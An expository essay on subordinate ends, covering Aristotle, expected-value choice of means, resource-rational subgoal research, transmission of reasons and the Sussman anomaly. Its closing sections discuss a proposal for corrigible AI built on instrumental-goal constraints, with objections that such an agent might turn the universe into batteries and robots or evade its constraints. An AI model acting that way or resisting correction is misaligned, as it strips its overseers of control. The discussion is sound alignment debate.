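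Scholars still dispute what Aristotle means when he defines the human good as activity in accordance with "the best and most complete" virtue. Baker (2019), in *What is 'the best and most perfect virtue'?*, describes one camp that takes this virtue to be theoretical wisdom alone and another that takes it to include the other virtues. Baker (2021), in *A Monistic Conclusion to Aristotle's Ergon Argument*, defends the first reading.

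### How the highest end changes the lower ones

These readings disagree about what it means for one end to serve another. Suppose the doctor spends her Thursdays teaching nurses and, as the plain dominant reading has it, her highest end is contemplation. Teaching then serves contemplation by producing something else, such as income or a peaceful town, that gives her time to think. Hardie compares the statesman, on this view, to a foreman whose workmen are building an observatory so that someone else can look at the stars. The doctor should teach exactly as much as her contemplation requires. She might also have to contemplate less for a while because, as Hardie points out, a ruling passion pursued without restraint can defeat itself.

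On an inclusive reading, teaching can serve her highest end just by being part of a good life, so she doesn't have to show that it produces anything. She still has to decide how much room to give it beside her family and her patients, and most of her reasoning about how to live is specification of this kind. If her highest end is a dominant one, then once it is definite, most of her reasoning is about finding what would bring it about.

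The inclusive reading faces a problem when the parts conflict. If teaching and family life are both parts of living well and neither serves anything further, the doctor cannot settle a clash between them by asking which does more for some common end. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, raises a similar difficulty for Wiggins, who relies on the wise person's appreciation of the situation to resolve conflicts between virtues.

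Kraut would ask whether teaching exercises the teacher's virtues or gives her what she needs to exercise them. Richardson Lear would ask how far teaching has the kind of excellence that contemplation has in full. On this view, a class taught with real understanding serves the highest end even if it leaves the teacher no free time.

The readings also differ on when she could give up teaching. If it only pays for her leisure, she could stop as soon as she inherited enough money to cover that. If it is part of her living well, the inheritance could not replace it, and she would have to find something else worth doing on Thursdays.

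## Choosing among possible subordinate ends

The doctor has decided that closing the contaminated well would do a lot for the town's health, and she needs the council to agree. She could show the council a proper survey of the water, which would very probably persuade it but would take three weeks of her time. Or she could collect signatures for a petition, which would take half a week and might well fail. Aristotle would tell her to ask which means is easiest and best, but here the easiest means is not the most reliable.

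### Probability, worth and cost

A simple way to compare the two is to multiply each route's probability of success by the worth of the end and subtract the cost:

value of a route = (probability of success × worth of the end) − cost

Suppose the survey would succeed with probability 0.9 and the petition with probability 0.6. The doctor measures everything in weeks of her own work, so she values closing the well at the number of weeks she would give up to have it closed.

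| Worth of closing the well | Survey (0.9, cost 3) | Petition (0.6, cost 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 9.0 − 3 = 6.0 | 6.0 − 0.5 = 5.5 |
| 6 weeks | 5.4 − 3 = 2.4 | 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1 |

The doctor should do the survey if closing the well is worth ten weeks to her, but go with the petition if it is worth six, even though her end, the odds and the time each means takes are the same in both cases. The survey takes two and a half weeks more than the petition and adds 0.3 to the probability of success, so it is the better choice only if the end is worth more than 2.5 ÷ 0.3, or about eight and a third weeks. The best means therefore depends on how much the end matters as well as what it is. Two doctors who agree about the well and the council could reasonably choose different means, and an assistant told only to "get the well closed" would not know which to choose.

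She may also be able to try both. If she starts with the petition and does the survey only if the petition fails, her chance of success rises to 0.96 and she can expect to spend 1.7 weeks. If the end is worth ten weeks to her, this plan scores 7.9, better than either route alone. The calculation assumes that rejecting a petition would not make the council more stubborn, and that the town can wait.

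Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, argue that psychologists can study how people select goals much as they study other choices based on value. They review evidence that people weigh costs and benefits before committing to a goal. People learn what a goal is worth from experience, work it out from what they know, or infer it from what others pursue. A subgoal can also acquire a stored value if reaching it has often led to success. If petitions have worked for the doctor before, she may start one without weighing its costs and benefits.

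*Goals and the Structure of Experience*, a 2025 paper on goal-directed learning, points out that if an agent's goals determine what it values, those values cannot also explain how it selected the goals. This is less of a problem for subordinate ends, because the further end already supplies their value. The doctor can compare the survey with the petition by how much each would help get the well closed. This circularity is harder to avoid when she asks why she cares about the town's health.

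People also depart from the formula. In *Building momentum*, a 2025 study of how people persist with long-term goals, participants favoured goals on which they had already made progress, and as a result did worse than a computer agent that chose based only on what lay ahead. Progress can be a good reason to continue, since a half-finished petition takes less time to finish than a new one, but the participants gave past progress more weight than being closer to the goal would justify.

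### Why form subordinate ends at all

The formula compares routes that the doctor has already thought of, but it does not explain why she should aim at anything short of a healthy town. With unlimited time to think, she could list every possible sequence of actions, score each one, and carry out the best. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of AI systems that learn at several levels of detail, notes that an agent's most basic actions are always enough to express the best way of behaving. Subordinate ends therefore cannot improve on the best possible plan, but they can greatly reduce the thinking needed to find a good one.

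As with the General Problem Solver, a good halfway point greatly reduces the search. An agent with three choices at each of ten steps has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths to consider, but only 486 if it knows where it should be after five steps. If it knows where it should be after every second step, it has only 45.

People seem to run into this kind of limit. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, a 2015 study of human planning, used a task in which the number of paths doubled with each step people looked ahead, so looking five steps ahead meant comparing 32 paths and looking ten ahead meant comparing 1,024. The further ahead people looked, the less often they recalculated, as one would expect if they could do only a limited amount of calculation per step.

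### A badly chosen midpoint

The saving depends on knowing a good midpoint. If the agent picks a place seven steps from the start and seven from the end, it searches only 4,374 paths but takes fourteen steps instead of ten. If the midpoint is ten steps from both, the agent searches 118,098 paths, twice as many as it would have without a midpoint, and travels twice as far. In the worst case, there is no way from the midpoint to the end, and the agent might wrongly conclude that the end is impossible when it could be reached by another route.

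A midpoint on the best route can still be a poor choice. On a ten-step route with three options at each step, a midpoint after two steps leaves the agent eight more to plan, and the two searches cover 6,570 paths.

Sometimes a longer route is worth taking because it is easier to plan. *A space of goals*, a 2022 paper on agents that can process only limited information, gives the example of "aiming off", a technique mountaineers use in poor visibility. A walker looking for a bridge in fog heads for a point well upstream of it, so that when she reaches the river she knows to turn downstream. If she had aimed straight at the bridge and missed, she would not know which way to turn.

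Dividing a task can also go wrong when an agent plans for two ends separately and then combines the plans. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a rat that wants a big cheese, with a small blue cheese to one side of its path and a small pink cheese to the other. The best route to the big and blue cheeses curves one way, and the best route to the big and pink cheeses curves the other way. Averaging the two routes could send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals before planning a route. The doctor would have the same trouble if she planned one round for her northern patients and another for her eastern ones, and then averaged the two.

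### Balancing the route against the work of planning

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, modelled how an agent should choose its subgoals when thinking takes effort. In their example, you want to walk from work to the post office, a journey you rarely make. You could work out the quickest route, but you know a café roughly on the way. It may be easier to plan a route to the café and another from there to the post office, even if you end up walking a little further.

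The model has three levels. At the lowest, **action-level planning**, a search algorithm finds a path from a starting place *s* to a subgoal *z*. The reward for planning to that subgoal is:

*R*(*s*, *z*) = Σ *P*(*π*, *t* | *s*, *z*) × (−|*π*| − *t*)

Here *π* is a path, |*π*| is its length, and *t* is how long the algorithm runs before finding it. *P* is the probability that the algorithm finds that path in that time, and the sum covers all possible paths and times. The reward is minus the expected path length, minus the expected search time.

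The middle level, **subtask-level planning**, chooses the best sequence of subgoals on the way to a goal *g*, given a set of available subgoals *Z*:

*V*(*s*, *g*, *Z*) = the largest value of *R*(*s*, *z*) + *V*(*z*, *g*, *Z*)

The agent may pick *z* from *Z* or choose *g* itself and go straight there. The value is zero once it reaches *g*. Suppose the direct route to the post office is 12 units long and takes 40 units of search to find, for a total value of −52. The route to the café is 6 units long and takes 8 units of search, and the route from the café to the post office is 8 units long and takes 12, for a total value of −34. Stopping at the café is therefore better, although the walk is 2 units longer.

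At the highest level, **task decomposition**, the agent chooses the set of subgoals. Correa and colleagues assume that people use the same subgoals for many different journeys in the same place, so they average over all of them:

*V*(*Z*) = Σ *p*(*s*, *g*) × *V*(*s*, *g*, *Z*)

where *p*(*s*, *g*) is how often the agent has to get from *s* to *g*. The best set is the one with the highest average. In an earlier version of the model, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, used this to explain why a central train station makes a good subgoal and a friend's house across town usually does not. The station lies near good routes to many places, while the house is of use only for visiting the friend.

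The model treats a step of walking and a step of searching as equal effort, though most people would rather think for another second than walk another street. It also ignores the effort of choosing among subgoals, so adding another subgoal can never make the agent worse off. If every place in town were a subgoal, the agent could get everywhere with almost no search. To compare places, Correa and colleagues therefore scored each one as if it were the only subgoal available. They acknowledge that finding the best set by trying every possibility would take more work than solving the original task. An agent would need to reuse its subgoals many times or have an easier way to find them.

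### Why a subgoal helps some searches and not others

Whether a subgoal saves any work depends on how the agent searches. Breadth-first search looks at every place one step from the start, then every place two steps away, and continues outward until it finds the goal. On open ground, doubling the distance roughly quadruples the area searched. If the agent searches for a subgoal halfway to the goal and then searches again from there, the two searches together cover about half the area of a single search. In one of the grids in Correa and colleagues' 2020 paper, breadth-first search visited 49 squares without a subgoal and 26 with the best one.

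A **random walk** moves to a neighbouring place at random until it reaches the goal. Making it reach a subgoal first never shortens the walk on average. In the preprint of the later paper, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) explain this with "hitting times", the average number of moves a random walk takes to get from one place to another. The hitting time from the start to the subgoal plus the hitting time from the subgoal to the goal is never less than the hitting time from the start to the goal.

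A triangle of places A, B and C shows why. A random walk from A takes two moves on average to reach B. If it has to visit C first, it takes four on average, two to reach C and two more to reach B. Half the time its first move takes it to B, and it has to continue because it has not yet been to C. The two averages are equal only when every route to the goal passes through the subgoal. If C lies on the only road from A to B, for example, the walk takes four moves on average whether or not it has to visit C first.

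The doctor's letters to donors are a little like this. Deciding that she must first get a gift from the brewer does not help if she writes to people at random until someone gives enough money for the clinic. But if she is systematically working out who knows whom, aiming first for an introduction to the brewer might save her a lot of trouble.

### Betweenness

**Betweenness centrality** measures how often a place lies on the shortest paths between other places. Suppose the doctor's town has seven stops. A, B and C are north of the river, and a road joins each of them to the other two. D, E and F are south of the river and are connected in the same way. The seventh stop, M, is the only bridge, and it joins C to D.

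The six stops other than M form fifteen pairs. In nine of these pairs, the stops are on opposite sides of the river, so the shortest path between them crosses the bridge and M lies between them. C lies between eight pairs, because anyone going from A or B to the bridge or beyond has to pass through it. D also lies between eight, for the same reason on the other side. A, B, E and F lie between none. When two places have several equally short paths between them, each path gets an equal share of the count.

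The bridge is a **bottleneck**, a place that connects two parts of a network with few other links between them. It has only two neighbours, while C and D have three each, so counting neighbours (a measure called degree centrality) would miss it. A doctor planning a visit across the river can first work out how to get to the bridge, then reuse that route for every other visit across the river.

### The subgoals people choose

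Other researchers had offered different accounts of how people divide up a task. Solway and colleagues (2014) proposed that people split it into the parts that allow the shortest description of all the best solutions, which can share parts. According to Tomov and colleagues (2020), people group places into regions, with many connections inside each region and few between regions.

Earlier experiments could not easily distinguish such accounts, because they mostly used networks with an obvious bottleneck, and nearly every theory predicts that people will choose the bottleneck. Correa and colleagues therefore compared the theories on all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight places. The version of their model that used *iterative deepening* came close to betweenness. Iterative deepening tries all paths of one step, then starts again with all paths of up to two steps, and so on. It finds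 the shortest path, as breadth-first search does, but repeats a lot of work to use less memory. The version that used a random walk came closer to counting neighbours.

Only 1,676 of the networks had enough long journeys for an experiment, and Correa and colleagues picked 30 of these at random. Each participant saw eight icons in a circle, in an order that gave no clue to which were connected. They moved from icon to icon to reach a target. The screen showed only the connections from the current icon during a journey, but participants could look at all the connections after every four journeys. They made 30 journeys of two or more steps, alternating with one-step journeys that evened out how often they visited each icon. Otherwise, people might have named an icon as a subgoal just because they had seen it often.

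Participants then answered questions about ten journeys. For each, they first chose a place they would visit on the way, and later said which place, if any, they would set as a subgoal. Finally, they said where they would like to be able to teleport. Of the 952 people who finished, Correa and colleagues included the 806 who had taken short enough routes.

The table shows how much better each theory predicted the answers than random guessing did. Higher numbers are better, but they can be compared only within a column.

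| Theory | Named as a subgoal | Would visit on the way | Would teleport to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Model with iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Model with breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Solway and colleagues | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Tomov and colleagues | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| How often people had visited the place | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
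| Number of neighbours | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| Model with a random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Betweenness predicted people's answers best on all three questions. Among the accounts that start from what a subgoal is for, the model with iterative deepening did best. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like betweenness as an easier substitute for working out how much effort planning would take. This would explain why betweenness fits so well, but the experiment does not show that people prefer central places *because* such places make planning easier. It also did not reveal how the participants searched, and the model depends heavily on how people search.

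The link between what people said and what they did was fairly weak. When several routes were equally short, participants had taken one through the place they later named as a subgoal 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 70.5 per cent expected from a random choice among them. People who named subgoals more often also took shorter routes, though perhaps careful people simply do both. Because the instructions suggested that subgoals might be helpful, the experiment is better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of whether they would have set any on their own.

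An older result also fits the model badly. Solway and colleagues asked people where to put a bus stop to help with deliveries around a network, and most chose the bottlenecks. When Correa and colleagues ran their 2020 model on the same network with breadth-first search, no subgoal saved enough work to be worthwhile. They suggest that choosing a bus stop may involve a different process from planning a journey. That is plausible, but if so, a preference for bottlenecks is not in itself evidence that people are reducing the work of planning.

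### Subgoals in machines

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the simplest version, it chooses one small action at a time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, also let it choose larger units of behaviour, which they called **options**, such as picking up an object or going to lunch.

An option has three parts: the situations in which the agent can start it, a rule for what to do in each situation along the way, and a condition for stopping. Because the rule covers each situation, an option for going to lunch can include stepping round a puddle. In Correa and colleagues' model, aiming for a subgoal is a simple kind of option that the agent can start anywhere and that stops when the agent reaches the subgoal. More general options could stop at any of several places, or stop with a certain probability.

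Sutton and colleagues also proposed using subgoals to improve options, but the program still needs to find useful subgoals. Many researchers have looked for bottlenecks, such as doorways between rooms. A program that has learned to reach a doorway can use that skill for any errand in the next room. Some methods look for states that link two well-connected regions, and others for states that the program passes through when it succeeds but not when it fails. Klissarov and colleagues also describe newer methods that find subgoals in recordings of past behaviour or with the help of large language models. They say it is still unclear what makes a good way of dividing up a task.

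Subgoals can help a learning program in ways that Correa and colleagues' equations do not cover. A program can try new behaviour in longer stretches instead of one action at a time. When something goes wrong, it has a few large decisions to check instead of many small ones. It can also predict the result of a whole option at once, so small errors have less chance to build up over a long plan.

These benefits come with drawbacks. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill saves the robot from relearning the movements, but if a door is stuck and needs a push and a jiggle, the skill may fail where a robot that chose each movement separately would have succeeded. Finding subgoals also takes computing time and sometimes extra trials, which are worthwhile only if the program uses the subgoals often enough afterwards.

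Some programs set their own goals in order to learn. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of such programs, explains that some goals are too easy to learn from and others are impossible, so one approach is to pick goals of medium difficulty. But a program may sometimes reach a goal by luck without getting better at it, so other programs estimate their rate of improvement on each goal and choose the goals where it is highest. A nurse in training might likewise practise on the cases she is learning most from, even if treating others would help the town more that week. Her practice is still a subordinate end, valuable for what it will enable her to do later.

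Research on machines may also help explain how people could favour places with high betweenness without calculating it exactly, which would require finding the shortest paths between every pair of places. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained neural networks to predict shortest paths in the 30 networks from Correa and colleagues' experiment and in some larger ones. When several paths were equally short, the neural networks developed a bias towards those through places with high betweenness, even though all of those paths had appeared equally often in training. Adding one-step journeys to even out the visits to each place did not remove the bias. Some of the neural networks also showed it on maps they had not been trained on.

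Neural networks that Li and McClelland trained on random walks did not develop the preference. This suggests that the preference comes from learning to cross a place efficiently, not just from getting to know it. People might pick it up in the same way, without calculating anything about the map as a whole. The comparison is limited, though, because the networks learned from ready-made shortest paths, while people have to find their own, and because the effect was small. One type of network could fill in the places on a path in any order, so Li and McClelland checked whether it started with the places that people would choose as subgoals. It did not, and it usually filled in the places with high betweenness partway through.

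In most of the neural networks, the preference was strongest early in training and weakened as the networks learned more journeys. Li and McClelland expect the same change in people. A newcomer to the doctor's town might plan every trip by way of the bridge, while someone who had lived there for years would rely on it less because she would already know the way.

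## What an end justifies, and how subordinate ends interfere

The doctor has reason to make her town healthy, and this seems to give her reason to have the well closed and to spend three weeks surveying the water. Philosophers call this **transmission**, because the reason for an end passes to the means. The idea is hard to give up, because without it she would have no reason to write to donors. But bad means can also serve good ends. Poisoning the councillors who want the well kept open would help to close it, yet her concern for health doesn't seem to give her even a weak reason to poison them.

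### Raz's facilitative principle

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) proposed the facilitative principle. If an agent has a reason to do something and no competing reason defeats it, the agent has reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the possible plans that would help them do it. A plan is a series of steps leading to the point where the agent can act. For example, someone with an undefeated reason to be in Oxford has reason to fill the car with petrol and drive there, to take the train, or to beg a lift from a friend.

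The principle does not depend on what the agent wants. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and does not have feeding her two-year-old as one of her ends. She still has reason to feed the child, so she has reason to buy food. Conversely, making murder one's goal gives one no reason to buy poison.

The word "undefeated" also matters. Suppose you can see only one of three good films tonight. A and B are equally good choices, and both are better than C. Raz says you have reason to buy a ticket for A and reason to buy one for B, but none to buy one for C. If you buy a ticket for A, you then have a better reason to see A, and your reason to buy a ticket for B disappears.

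Reasons for means also depend more on circumstances than reasons for ends do. If your grandmother lives on Easter Island and an air strike has stopped all flights, you may still have a reason to visit her today, but you have no reason to buy a plane ticket.

Different plans have different drawbacks and side benefits, so the reasons for them differ in strength. A duty to be in Oxford by noon gives you a reason to buy a train ticket but not a duty to buy one, since you could drive. Raz adds that you have reason to take a step in a plan only if you have adopted the plan. The doctor has reason to buy sample bottles if she is doing the survey, but not if she has settled on the petition.

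### Testing simpler principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests transmission with some principles that are simpler than Raz's. They come in three strengths:

- **Ought:** if you ought to achieve the end, you ought to take the means.
- **Strong Reasons:** if you have a reason to achieve the end, you have an equally strong reason to take the means.
- **Weak Reasons:** if you have a reason to achieve the end, you have *some* reason to take the means.

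Each has a version for necessary means and one for sufficient means, which makes six. According to Ought Necessity, for example, if you ought to achieve an end, you ought to take any means necessary for it.

Suppose you ought to take a job in Alaska. Flying would get you there, but the fare is more than you would earn, and a merchant ship will take you for free. You presumably ought not to fly, so Ought Sufficiency is false. The example doesn't refute the two Reasons principles, because you might still have some reason to fly, even though the cost outweighs it.

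That reply is less convincing when the means is terrible. In an example from John Broome, you have reason to relieve your hunger, and could do so by eating a sandwich or by killing yourself. Many people would deny that your hunger gives you any reason to kill yourself, but all the Sufficiency principles imply that it does. Raz's principle seems to imply this too, since nothing defeats your reason to relieve your hunger when you could eat a sandwich.

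A similar case counts against Strong and Weak Reasons Necessity. You have reason to improve your college's policy, but every change needs unanimous approval and an old don votes against them all. Killing him is a necessary means, so both principles imply that you have a reason to kill him. Ought Necessity avoids this result because, if improving the policy requires murder, you no longer ought to improve it. Raz can avoid it in a similar way, because the need for murder plausibly defeats the reason to improve the policy.

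In another case, a hospital doctor is certain to give a patient Drug 1, which is enough to relieve his pain. Adding Drug 2 would neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug, which would also relieve the pain. Drug 2 would help to cause the relief, but it is superfluous. If the doctor had even a weak reason to give Drug 2, that reason should outweigh the reasons against once giving it took little enough money and effort. But she should not give it however little it took, which suggests that she has no reason to do so. Necessary means never raise this problem, because without them the agent would not achieve the end.

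The other standard case is Professor Procrastinate, whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced in 1986. He ought to review a book, and to do so he must accept the invitation. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. Professor Dispatch has the same invitation and would write hers promptly. Dispatch should accept, but it is less clear that Procrastinate should, so his case casts doubt on Ought Necessity and Strong Reasons Necessity. It does not cast doubt on Weak Reasons Necessity, since he may have some reason to accept, though less than Dispatch has.

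| Principle | Cases that tell against it |
|---|---|
| Ought Necessity | Procrastinate |
| Strong Reasons Necessity | The don, Procrastinate |
| Weak Reasons Necessity | The don |
| Ought Sufficiency | The flight, the sandwich, the second drug |
| Strong Reasons Sufficiency | The sandwich, the second drug |
| Weak Reasons Sufficiency | The sandwich, the second drug |

No principle gets through every case. To keep one, a philosopher has to explain away at least one intuition.

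### Reasons that sound odd to mention

Mark Schroeder explains the case of the don and the sandwich by arguing that when people say there is a reason to do something, listeners take them to mean a reason strong enough to matter. It would therefore sound absurd to mention a reason for killing the don even if there were one, because the reasons against it are so much stronger. Raz has defended his own view in a similar way.

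Kiesewetter and Gertken give two replies in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?* First, a reason can be massively outweighed and still be worth mentioning. We have much stronger reasons to save a thousand valuable paintings from destruction than to save one other painting, but it does not sound odd to say that we have a reason to save the one. The second reply concerns a president with a mild headache, who could cure it by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds of thousands of others. Even if we agree beforehand that "a reason" may be a very weak one, it sounds false that the headache gives him a reason to launch the missile.

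Schroeder's explanation does not help with the second drug either. When giving Drug 2 has almost no drawbacks, hardly anything could outweigh a reason for giving it, so it should not sound odd to say there is such a reason.

Kiesewetter and Gertken conclude that a reason for an end is a reason to take *a* means to it, but not a reason to take each particular means. They compare this with Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good piles of hay. The ass had a decisive reason to eat some hay, but no decisive reason to eat from one pile rather than the other. Similarly, the president has reason to do something about his headache, and launching the missile would do something about it, but it does not follow that he has a reason to launch the missile.

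They add that reasons may transmit to the best means, or to any means tied for best. You would then have a reason to board the free ship to Alaska and a reason to eat the sandwich. The hospital doctor would have a reason to give Drug 1 and none to give Drug 2.

This seems the best account of means that are not necessary. But it does not resolve the case of the don, because Kiesewetter and Gertken accept that reasons transmit to necessary means, and killing him is necessary. They could add Raz's condition that the reason for the end must be undefeated. Otherwise, they would have to accept that there is a very weak reason to kill him.

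### What Professor Procrastinate ought to do

Procrastinate's case is different because the problem is what he will do after accepting the invitation, not the means itself. In the formula for comparing routes, accepting is no more burdensome for him than for Dispatch, but his probability of success is close to zero.

White's *Transmission Failures* (2016) discusses a similar example of Broome's. You ought to see your doctor today, and to do that you must take the day off work. But you know if you take the day off, you will sit at home feeling anxious and never go. *Actualists* hold that what you ought to do now can depend on what you will freely do later. They say you ought to see the doctor, but since you won't, you ought to go to work. *Possibilists* hold that only what you will be able to do matters. They say you ought to take the day off, because you could then see the doctor.

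Benjamin Kiesewetter defends Ought Necessity and rejects the actualist verdict. He argues that when you conclude you ought to do something, you have finished deliberating, and it would be irrational not to intend to do it. If the actualist were right, you could correctly believe both that you ought to see the doctor and that you ought to go to work. You would then be irrational whatever you intended, since you know you cannot do both. Kiesewetter concludes that if you ought to do each of two things, it must be possible to do both, a principle called **joint satisfiability**.

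He also argues that a reason to do one thing is an equally strong reason not to do anything incompatible with it. If you have a reason to hear Radiohead tonight, you have an equally strong reason not to go to the Portishead concert instead. Likewise, if you have most reason to see the doctor, you have an equally strong reason not to go to work.

Even so, taking a day off just to sit at home seems foolish. Kiesewetter explains this by saying that you also ought to make sure that, *if* you will not see the doctor, you do not take the day off. You can meet this requirement by seeing the doctor, so it does not imply that you ought to go to work.

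White replies that the same reasoning would also require you to put on a tinfoil hat if you miss the appointment, a requirement you could likewise meet by seeing the doctor. But if you miss the appointment, you get nothing right by putting on the hat, whereas you do seem to get something right by going to work. Kiesewetter's conditional therefore does not explain why it matters what you do if you miss the appointment.

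White also denies that actualism makes it irrational to believe the truth. The two "oughts" conflict only because you are already failing to do what you think you should. If you could form a firm intention to see the doctor, it would no longer be true that you ought to go to work, so you would not have to intend incompatible things. He accepts only a weaker form of joint satisfiability, which allows two incompatible oughts when one holds only because you will not do what the other requires.

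White has the stronger argument. The tinfoil hat case undermines Kiesewetter's explanation, and actualism gives more useful advice about subordinate ends. If the doctor knows that she will abandon the survey after a week, starting it will lose her a week and leave the well open, so she should collect signatures instead. Raz agrees at least about the extreme case, saying in a footnote that there is no reason to take steps towards something a person certainly will not do, whether or not that person could do it. This does not excuse Procrastinate, who still ought to write the review.

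### When a means to a means defeats the end

Transmission can also fail along a chain. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Ryan Millsap, Kenny is preparing a display about Marie Antoinette that needs a cake as well as some bread, so he has reason to bake the two of them. He cannot do this without baking a loaf, so he has reason to bake a loaf. One way to bake a loaf is to bake a giant one. But a giant loaf would leave no flour for the cake, so he presumably has no reason to bake it.

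In an example from Kiesewetter and Gertken, you have reason to make your friend happy, and buying him a present would do that. You could pay for the present by stealing his money, and you could steal his money by killing him. If a reason to pursue an end always gave you a reason to take any means to it, your reason to make him happy would give you a reason to kill him.

Millsap also shows that combining Weak Reasons Necessity with Weak Reasons Sufficiency would give people a reason to do anything. Suppose the doctor has reason to close the well. She cannot close it without doing at least one of two things, closing the well or burning down the school, so she has reason to do at least one of them. Burning down the school is a sufficient means of doing that, so she has reason to burn it down.

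Kiesewetter and Gertken's remedy is to start only from *final* reasons, which are reasons that do not come from being a means to something else. Killing your friend is not a means to making him happy, so the final reason to make him happy gives you no reason to kill him. Likewise, the giant loaf is not a means to the display, and burning down the school is not a means to closing the well. Chains of necessary means do not need this restriction, because whatever is necessary for a necessary means is also necessary for the end.

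The doctor's reason to write to donors therefore comes from the town's health and not from the money alone. She can still work backward one step at a time, but she has to check each new step against her final end. Raz reaches a similar result by attaching reasons to whole plans. No workable plan for Kenny's display includes a giant loaf, so the display gives Kenny no reason to pursue one.

### The Sussman anomaly

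Planning programs can make Kenny's mistake if they work on one subgoal at a time. The standard illustration is the Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The program can move one block at a time, to the table or onto another block, but it cannot move a block or put anything on it while another block is on top.

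The goal divides into two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C". Suppose the program finishes one before it starts the other. If it begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It now needs to put B on C, but A is on top of B, so it has to take A off again.

If the program begins with "B on C", it can achieve that in one move. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a stack of three. To free A, the program has to take B off C, which undoes the subgoal it has just achieved.

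| Method | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Finish "A on B" first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| Finish "B on C" first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Interleave the two | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

The shortest solution *interleaves* the subgoals. The program moves C to the table as a step towards "A on B", leaves that subgoal unfinished while it puts B on C, and then puts A on B. Reordering the subgoals would not be enough, because the program has to interrupt one to complete the other. Builders routinely interleave tasks too. If the doctor's brother plasters the clinic's walls before the plumber lays the pipes, somebody will have to break the plaster open.

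### Subordinate ends with built-in constraints

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, argue that subordinate ends already carry constraints against this kind of interference. They imagine someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. The baker does not care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the baker has to go out for cocoa powder first, and if the oven melts during that trip, or the baker smashes the eggs in the rush to leave, there will be no cake. The subordinate end is therefore to get cocoa without ruining the other things the cake needs.

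A second example is a chef whose final goal is a restaurant's long-term success. When a customer orders a cake, baking it is a subordinate end. The chef does not know what the next customers will order, and so should avoid wasting ingredients or damaging tools that other dishes might need. Other chefs are working too, so the chef should put leftover eggs back where the others will look for them. Most dishes also require clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about this cake might take over all three, but one who cares about the restaurant leaves them available and may even wipe down a counter for someone else.

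The blocks show how such a constraint could work. At the start, "A on B" is two moves away and "B on C" is one. Suppose the program may take a step towards one subgoal only if that step does not put the other further away. It cannot begin by putting B on C, because "A on B" would then be three moves away. Moving C to the table brings "A on B" closer and leaves "B on C" where it was. The program then cannot put A on B, since that would put "B on C" two moves away, so it puts B on C and then A on B, completing the three-move solution.

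But a strict constraint would sometimes leave the program stuck. Suppose B starts on C, and C starts on A. "B on C" is already true, but the program has to undo it to free A. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post made the same point about the restaurant. A head chef may have to close the kitchen for renovation, which stops all the other chefs from cooking for a while even though the renovation helps the restaurant.

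### An agent with no final goal

Wentworth and Lorell hope that these constraints could help make AI systems **corrigible**, which means roughly that the systems let people correct them or shut them down. The constraints protect only ends that serve the same final goal, and Wentworth and Lorell admit that the chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. But if people with very different final goals mostly need the same few things, an agent that left those things available would rarely get in anyone's way. They therefore suggest building an agent with no final goal, whose highest goals would be constrained the way subordinate ends are.

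In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the other chefs are safe only because they share the restaurant's end. Two agents who know they want the same thing will coordinate whether or not their goals are instrumental. Another reader pointed out that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. An agent could likewise respect everything people usually need and still harm creatures with different needs.

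The reader who raised the point about shared ends also asked who owns the restaurant, since something has to direct the chefs towards its success. Another reader pictured goals as a network with an arrow from each goal to the one it serves. Without a final goal, every goal serves another, so a finite network must contain a circle. Someone in such a circle, who works only to eat and eats only to work, cannot tell how much of either is enough.

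One critic predicted that an agent built this way would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots, because those are useful for almost anything. The reply in the post's defense was that each subordinate end is a problem to solve within constraints, and that many different final goals might share roughly the same constraints. If converting the universe interfered with most other goals, the constraints would forbid it. Any batteries and robots the agent did build would be easy for others to use.

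The critic found this clearer but thought fixed constraints tend to be too easy to evade or so strict that the agent can hardly act. A corrigible agent avoids paralysis by asking the person it works for when it is unsure, but an agent with no final goal might have nobody to ask. Other readers doubted that the constraints would hold during conflict. In war, each side has reason to spoil the other's plans. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else would also not need to keep their resources available.

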